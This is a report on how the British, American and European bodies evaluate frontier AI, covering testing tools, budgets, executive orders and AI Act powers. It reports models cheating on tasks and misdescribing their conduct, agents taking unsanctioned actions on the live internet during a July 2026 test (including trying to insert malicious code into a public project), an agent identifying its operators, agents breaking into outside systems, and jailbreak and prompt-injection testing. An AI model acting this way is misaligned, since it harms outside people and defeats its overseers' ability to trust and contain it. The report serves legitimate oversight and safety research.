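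A dozen runs are plenty when the difference is large, as it was between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. An institute therefore needs statisticians as well as hackers, at least to decide where more runs are worth the money. AISI has released a tool for this, optstop, which keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

### Reading the logs and reporting the result

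A model may appear to succeed at a task by cheating. AISI examined runs by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating here means breaking the task's rules or avoiding the intended solution, whether or not the model intends to deceive. If testers count those runs as successes, they overstate the model's ability. They can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, because the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

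Nobody can read every word of a run that uses tens of millions of tokens. AISI combines automated scanning with reading by experts, and has published two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect. It treats its cheating rates as minimums because the automated monitor can miss cases. AISI can also use the logs to find out why a model failed. When Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial machinery. Logs of successful attacks can contain working methods, so the institute has to store them securely.

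A developer needs a report with enough technical detail to fix a weakness, while a minister needs one that explains what the result means for hospitals, banks and power stations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says findings also go to national security partners and counterparts abroad.

The judgement about Zero Energy that matters most to the public came from the NCSC, whose deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise a share of British company networks on their own. That judgement rests on what the NCSC knows about the state of those networks, which AISI could not have learned from a simulation. Haigh also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He advised organisations to fix known flaws within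 hours instead of days and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. He expected open models with similar abilities during 2027.

### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

Much of the software for these steps is free. AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

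In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods that surround a test. It has five parts, which AISI calls layers:

- **Evaluate** covers Inspect itself and how to make tests repeatable and comparable between models.
- **Isolate** deals with running them safely, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** manages the link to the companies' models, so that an institute can check who used what and control the cost.
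- **Run** provides researchers with machines, data and computing power.
- **Scale** explains how to run the largest open models on a supercomputer.

Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because building some of the same features itself would have taken months. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. AISI says other government institutes, which it doesn't name, have adopted Inspect and its tools for isolating agents. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main program.

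These accounts come from AISI's own announcement, so they are bound to be favourable. But two competent private testers would be unlikely to build their work on poor software. AISI says every team that attempts serious evaluation otherwise develops much of this from scratch, so the software could spare a new institute a lot of work. The institute would still have to find its own staff, persuade companies to share their models and write unpublished tests. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that building its own sets of tests had taken thousands of hours.

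### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that in 10 of those runs agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

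In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. This is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one connected series, and some agents used material that others had left online.

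AISI had followed common practice in allowing internet access and switching off the developers' filters, to see what the models could do with a real attacker's resources. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI had no system for watching a test while it ran, so the security team caught the activity through general monitoring. In some runs, errors in the instructions had also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that problem too.

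In April AISI had reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite precautions. No agent broke out of isolation in July, but the two episodes suggest that AISI's testing environments had not kept up with the models.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume after a first phase of improvements, which the NCSC had supported. There were three main changes:

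- AISI tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test instead of granting by default.
- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It changed how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. Staff should limit in advance what such a model could do, and check that the task is solvable in the intended way.

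AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. The tests still contained the set-up error that gave the models too much access, but this time the error affected only the result, not anyone outside the test. Turning the internet off makes the tests less realistic, since a real attacker would normally have access to it. AISI hopes to recover some of that realism by controlling more precisely what an agent can reach.

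An institute therefore needs a secure testing facility as much as it needs skilled staff or access to models. Without one, it may have to stop its most important tests just when new models arrive, or it may expose the public to the harm it was set up to prevent. A new institute could download Inspect, obtain a model without filters and repeat AISI's mistake. Developers also have good reason to lend such models only to testers who can contain them.

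The American institute and two security agencies gave similar advice on 16 October, when they published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The practices include limiting agents to an approved list of network connections, testing the controls before relying on them, and starting or resuming a test only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

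### How safeguard and biological tests differ

To test a model's safeguards, an institute needs the filters switched on. It also needs to know how they work, since a determined attacker might eventually find out. In 2025 AISI said its work had benefited from private tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided. An institute may need two versions of the same model, one with its protections and one without.

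AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its specialists take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round them. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that this time had increased from minutes to several hours, although AISI had found some way past the protections of every system it tested. The measure depends on the testers' skill, since a less skilled team would take longer and might conclude that the safeguards were stronger. Any jailbreak a team finds could work against a product already in public use, so the team needs rules for telling the company and for keeping the method secret in the meantime.

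Biological testing is harder to do realistically than cyber testing. An institute can safely see whether a model gains control of a network on a cyber range, but it can't let a model help make a dangerous virus to see whether its instructions work. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as experts' judgement of the model's answers or a comparison of how well novices do a harmless task with and without the model.

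The institute's staff include weapons inspectors and public health researchers, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. A model's correct answer to a test question may be dangerous, so the institute needs people with security clearance and rules on who may read, store or share the questions and answers. Similar rules apply to some cyber findings, but AISI could publish much of what it learned from its cyber ranges without giving anyone the means to carry out an attack.

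Chemistry presents some of the same difficulties. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American institute. Experts chose the questions, evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale kept the data private so that models could not learn the answers in training. Across about 30 frontier models, the typical score was about 50% and the best was about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. A high score would show that a model knows the chemistry, but not that a beginner could use its answers to make anything.

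## The American centre, a testing unit inside a standards agency

The American institute has had three names in three years, but it has always been a small unit of NIST, the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In 2026 it published a detailed assessment of a Chinese model, lost two directors and then stopped publishing such assessments. That year President Trump also put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which new models are powerful enough for the government to review before release.

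### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and by that December its consortium had more than 280 member organisations, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

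In June 2025, under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The engineering society ASME reported the announcement in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

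The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies, its testing and its work on standards. But its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and no longer mentions authenticating AI-generated content, one of the centre's original tasks. The centre also gained tasks that have more to do with competition between countries. It assesses the capabilities and adoption of foreign models and checks them for backdoors, and it is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

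Some supporters of AI safety work welcomed the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the focus on evaluations and security showed the administration understood that innovation and security belonged together. He added that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority. By March 2026, however, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among five focus areas. The others were the international environment for American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries.

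The third name came from a 2026 executive order that required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. By October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Only the vocabulary seems to have changed. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about the centre as a research partner, still has the opening sentence of the mission statement from under the previous name. The current sentence differs only in using "SI" instead of "AI".

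### What NIST gives the centre, and what it can't give

NIST mainly contributes its experience in measurement. It has written guidance on how to evaluate models (AI 800-2), analyse the results statistically (AI 800-3) and monitor systems after release (AI 800-4). In July 2026 it also started a programme that grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

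NIST can also bring together people who might not attend a meeting called by a regulator or an intelligence agency. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, companies and universities took part in a May workshop on what to do when AI systems cause harm or come under attack. Five months later, the centre and two security agencies used that work in their ten practices for training and testing agents.

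NIST cannot compel a company to share a model or fix a weakness. The centre's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, so it has to coordinate with the defence department and the intelligence agencies on tests that require classified information. The centre also has a small budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal body has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. It proposes that the Department of Commerce sponsor a new research centre, run for the government by an outside organisation, to study AI, contribute to standards and identify security risks.

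The centre may have some influence through government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. A company that can ignore a test result may care more about it if the result affects a government contract.

### Agreements with developers

In 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow it to test models before and after release and to research the models' capabilities and security, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match directives from the secretary of commerce. The agreements are voluntary, like those in Britain.

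The centre evidently also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. It compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that lacked the filters the companies add to their public products. It almost certainly needed the companies' help to obtain those versions.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model on 16 June 2026. The centre finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with American and Chinese competitors in general ability, hacking, resistance to attack and compliance with dangerous requests.

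Staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers, so they needed no permission from Z.ai and sent the company no information about the tests. To check that they had set the model up properly, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics problems; scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The centre used 15 sets of tests and 35 models to estimate how GLM-5.2 compared with earlier models overall. Averaging the scores would have been misleading because some tests are much harder than others. Instead, staff used item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task at the same time. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the probability *p* of success is:

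*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of success. The centre scaled its results so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91% of the time. The centre can also use this method to estimate a missing score from the tests a model did take, as it did for one cyber result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model.

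By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The hacking result fits the British institute's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The table gives some of the individual scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
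|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

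The two software tests show why a government might want tests of its own. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which the centre wrote and kept private. Z.ai had rated its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Public problems may have ended up in the training data, but PortBench may also be better at separating strong models, so the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone trained on the answers.

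Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for hacking help, even when staff used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though the centre measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

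In another test, staff hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working as an agent. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system also developed harder attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these better than other open models but less well than the American closed ones.

These results show how GLM-5.2 behaves as downloaded, but a user can remove its refusals entirely. The centre acknowledged that the model might also behave differently through Z.ai's own service. The limits on the length of each test may have lowered the capability scores, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for finding the most that any of them could do. Even so, outside experts can see what the centre did and dispute it, which they can't do with the hacking test that the government was preparing for American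 models at the time.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. An early draft would have required government review before release. A later draft set a 90-day review period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and Trump abandoned it in May. In the final text, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

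The order also covers the defence of government networks, the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers, and a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, AI companies and operators of essential services coordinate the repair of software flaws. Its third section covers frontier models, and the process has five steps:

1. A group of agencies builds a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks.
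2. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency within the defence department, sets the threshold. It consults the National Cyber Director in the White House and CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
3. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
4. A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
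5. The model then goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the agencies help the developer to choose.

The centre's part in this is uncertain. Tom's Hardware lists NIST among the agencies that build the benchmark, along with the NSA and CISA. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) lists the Treasury instead of NIST. In either case, the NSA makes the most important decisions, and the centre's mandate to lead covers only unclassified evaluations.

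Taking part is voluntary. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* emphasises that the order prohibits agencies from treating it as a basis for compulsory licences, clearance or permits. A company could stay out, and one that took part could presumably release its model even if the government disliked the results. The 30 days therefore only give the government time to prepare its defences and persuade the company to make changes.

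A request from the White House can still be hard to refuse. Tom's Hardware noted that, shortly before Mythos appeared, the defence department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use a role in choosing trusted partners against companies that had fallen out with the administration. Three months later the White House made its request to withhold new models from Britain.

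The benchmark is secret for a good reason, since foreign hackers who knew which attacks it covered could work out what the government can detect. But Hickok objected that the secrecy covers much more than the test questions. Outsiders can't learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Many security specialists at the companies that run essential services won't know the results either, although they would have to defend against the attacks.

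The government could reduce this problem without revealing the test. It could publish how many models it has reviewed, what general kinds of ability it looked for and whether each developer has fixed the weaknesses. The British institute already publishes more than that about its cyber ranges.

### The framework that the White House finished but did not show

The order also called for a voluntary framework for how developers and the government would work together. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the administration had completed the framework by its deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not released the document, the measures it would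 use or the date companies would start using it.

The framework had probably not been published by 9 October, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described trusted partner status as having no established criteria. Such criteria are among the first things one would expect in a published framework. A bank or hospital that wanted early access to a model to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems could not find out how to qualify.

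### The centre without a permanent director

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from 8 November, is the most detailed account of the centre's condition in late 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. The centre has $10 million a year, which the news agency estimates is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The American institute had the same amount for 2024–25, but there are now more models to test and each test is more demanding.

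In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. On 24 November the news section of the centre's home page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

Despite the halt, the October practices for handling incidents and a chemistry benchmark that the centre developed with Scale AI appeared under its new name. The centre seems to have stopped publishing its own judgements about particular models, which are the hardest part of its work for anyone else to replace.

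The centre's place in government has also become less clear. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the centre's leaders needed to be closer because coordination with the Department of Commerce had been poor.

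In November the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still formally belonged to NIST. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

### Independence or influence

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, which in his view pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

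The argument about prominence is fairly strong. A technical finding is of little use if nobody with power reads it, and White House officials decide whether to ask a company to delay a model. If poor coordination with the Department of Commerce was delaying those decisions, more direct communication could help. The argument about money is weaker. The centre still had $10 million a year in November, and a president who wants it to have more can ask Congress while leaving the centre at NIST.

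The critics' argument also has a weakness, because the Department of Commerce had not protected the centre much. The April firing and the halt in public reports both came before the reported plan to move officials to the White House. But Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April, so White House officials may already have had some influence. The published accounts do not establish who ordered the halt or why.

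An institute close to the head of government can still publish uncomfortable findings. Since moving to the Cabinet Office, Britain's institute has published the report on its July incident and the letter of 29 November. However, it published the letter at the prime minister's request, and another prime minister might have kept it private.

A duty to publish would therefore probably do more for the American centre's independence than its place in the government. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of every assessment, with the dangerous details removed, and to explain to congressional committees whenever it withheld one. Staff could then work closely with the White House, and outsiders would notice if reports stopped.

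The centre's purpose is also in doubt because of the voluntary safety pact of September 2026, in which Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has left if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what a hired evaluator sees or end its contract. Although the centre also needs the companies' cooperation, it doesn't depend on their money.

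### Outside assessors at federally funded research centres

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' October proposal, focused instead on the NSA's power both to set the threshold for a covered frontier model and to decide whether a model meets it, which leaves nobody outside the agency in a position to catch its mistakes. She proposed that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities and non-profit organisations run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Her examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

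The assessors would evaluate developers' models before the agencies made the final decision. Liu compared this to FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment. The research centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and experience with the agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. She accepted that another step would take time and resources but thought this was manageable.

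Time could be a bigger problem than she allowed. If the assessors had to work within the 30 days, they would compete with the agencies for access, and a single run on a hard cyber range can take almost two days. They could save time by checking the benchmark and the threshold in advance and reviewing only the close cases.

The proposal would also protect better against technical errors than against political pressure. The centres are independent of the AI companies, but the defence department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. Their assessors might therefore hesitate to contradict the NSA. Publishing how often the assessors and the NSA disagreed, without naming the models, would make such hesitation easier to notice.

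Liu's second recommendation is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. This task suits a standards agency. The criteria would answer part of Londoño's objection, since a company could cite them if officials tried to exclude a partner for political reasons. NIST would need little money and no legal powers to do this, and would not have to disclose the secret benchmark.

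## The European AI Office, an evaluator with legal powers

The European AI Office can require developers to open their models for testing, while the British and American institutes have to ask. Since 2 August 2026, a developer that refuses to do so for a general-purpose AI model it has put on the European Union's market has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. By 4 December, the European Commission, which the Office is part of, had sent companies several rounds of questions but had not announced a compulsory test of any model.

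### One office, two jobs

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's technology department, not a separate agency, so the AI Act gives most of the relevant powers to "the Commission". The Commission lists six units and two advisers in the office, and their work ranges from robotics research to enforcement.

The AI Safety unit's work most resembles that of a safety institute. It looks at how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), which covered the Commission's announcement of the structure.

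The Office takes part in the Network because it faces the same measurement problems as the other members. To judge whether a developer has assessed a model's risks properly, it has to know what a proper assessment looks like. The Network's statements aren't binding, so membership doesn't limit the Office's enforcement. But the Office's membership might make other members more careful about what they share, since a finding could prompt an investigation.

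### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. These developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The news site Arab48 explained in October 2026 that an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from these extra duties, but that developers of models on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply.

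The Commission has four main powers to enforce these duties. They usually run from questions to tests, then changes to the model and fines.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Announced use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or when the scientific panel makes a justified request | Several rounds since August |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
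| Request changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | After preliminary findings and a chance to reply | None |

The process can start when a company that builds products on someone else's model reports a suspected breach through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It can also start with a report through the Office's whistleblower tool or a developer's own incident report. Before making a formal request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A formal request must include its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, an online text of that part of the Act.

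The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can check compliance, but only after finding that the information it has is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk without that finding, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The rules on access go well beyond what the British institute has described receiving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see the testers' questions and train its next model on them.

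CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, objected to the draft of these rules in April 2026, asking for more protection of models' integrity and security and for stronger rights of defence. The security objection is reasonable, since anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards. But the regulation doesn't require the Commission to copy the weights to Brussels. Testers could work on the developer's own machines, and outside experts must maintain security protocols.

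The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask for measures to reduce risk if, after an evaluation, it has a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and the article does not expressly require an evaluation or such a concern first. If a developer offers suitable commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

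A developer can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it falsely, refusing a requested measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and a start-up with almost no sales could pay up to €15 million. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

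In an emergency, the Commission can take interim measures before it opens such a case. The implementing regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears, at first sight, to have broken the Act. The measures could include keeping a model off the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

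### From the August requests to a possible formal case

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers and saw the process from their side.

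There were two sets of requests. The first covered security, testing by independent outsiders and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. These requests were for the missing summaries and details of how the companies followed copyright law.

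Developers of general-purpose models must answer these requests, though the title of each, "Simple request for information", could suggest that a reply is optional. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Companies are free to ignore a simple request about certain AI systems, as opposed to the models behind them, Mondaq explained.

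The Commission became more forceful after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems during the summer. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

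In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies facing questions. Accounts differ on when the Office first asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates this to October, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that specific questions had gone out on Friday 6 November. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

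Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

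### Staff, experts and outside evaluators

In May 2024 the Commission expected the Office to start work with more than 140 staff, but it did not report that number until 2026. Replying to a question from a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen wrote that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the question followed the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model.

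The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit had 71 people in total when the enforcement powers took effect. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in late 2024 that the two units needed at least 200. The Commission hopes to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 110 if nobody left.

Those posts depend on the 2027 budget, and many of the new staff won't test models. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission invites applications from lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technical experts. Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Candidates must have EU citizenship, know two EU languages and pass an official selection test. Xander Davies, the American who leads the British institute's red team, couldn't apply unless he also had EU citizenship.

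Pay is another obstacle. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, but AI companies pay far more, as they do in Britain. Some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for a decision, and at least two employees had moved to the British institute that year. The British institute reported about 90 technical staff in August 2025, roughly twice the AI Safety unit's whole workforce in 2026.

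Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser in May 2025, although dozens of people had applied. By December 2026 the Office had appointed one to support model testing.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts gives the Office expertise it would struggle to hire. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The panel can warn the Office about a systemic risk or ask the Commission to request information, and its members can carry out evaluations. However, it does not replace a permanent laboratory. The Office could also draw researchers and methods from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

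The Commission can also buy evaluations through a public tender, or choose experts from a list after an open call. This could be quicker than hiring and would give it access to people who don't want to become officials. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they have already done evaluations for the Commission. Neither automatically disqualifies an expert, but the best private evaluators often work for developers. Irregular, for example, was Anthropic's testing partner in the evaluations that led to its three break-ins. Strict independence rules could therefore exclude some of the most experienced testers.

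In September the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests of advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would be unwise to hurry this work, because agents reached the live internet in July even from the systems of the British institute, which had far more experience of testing. A regulator that caused such an incident would also find it awkward to fine a company for a similar one.

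The same staff also have other work. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Office shares responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a ban that took effect on 2 December. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Enforcing it takes different skills from testing whether a model can take over a company's network.

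### Does compulsion solve the access problem?

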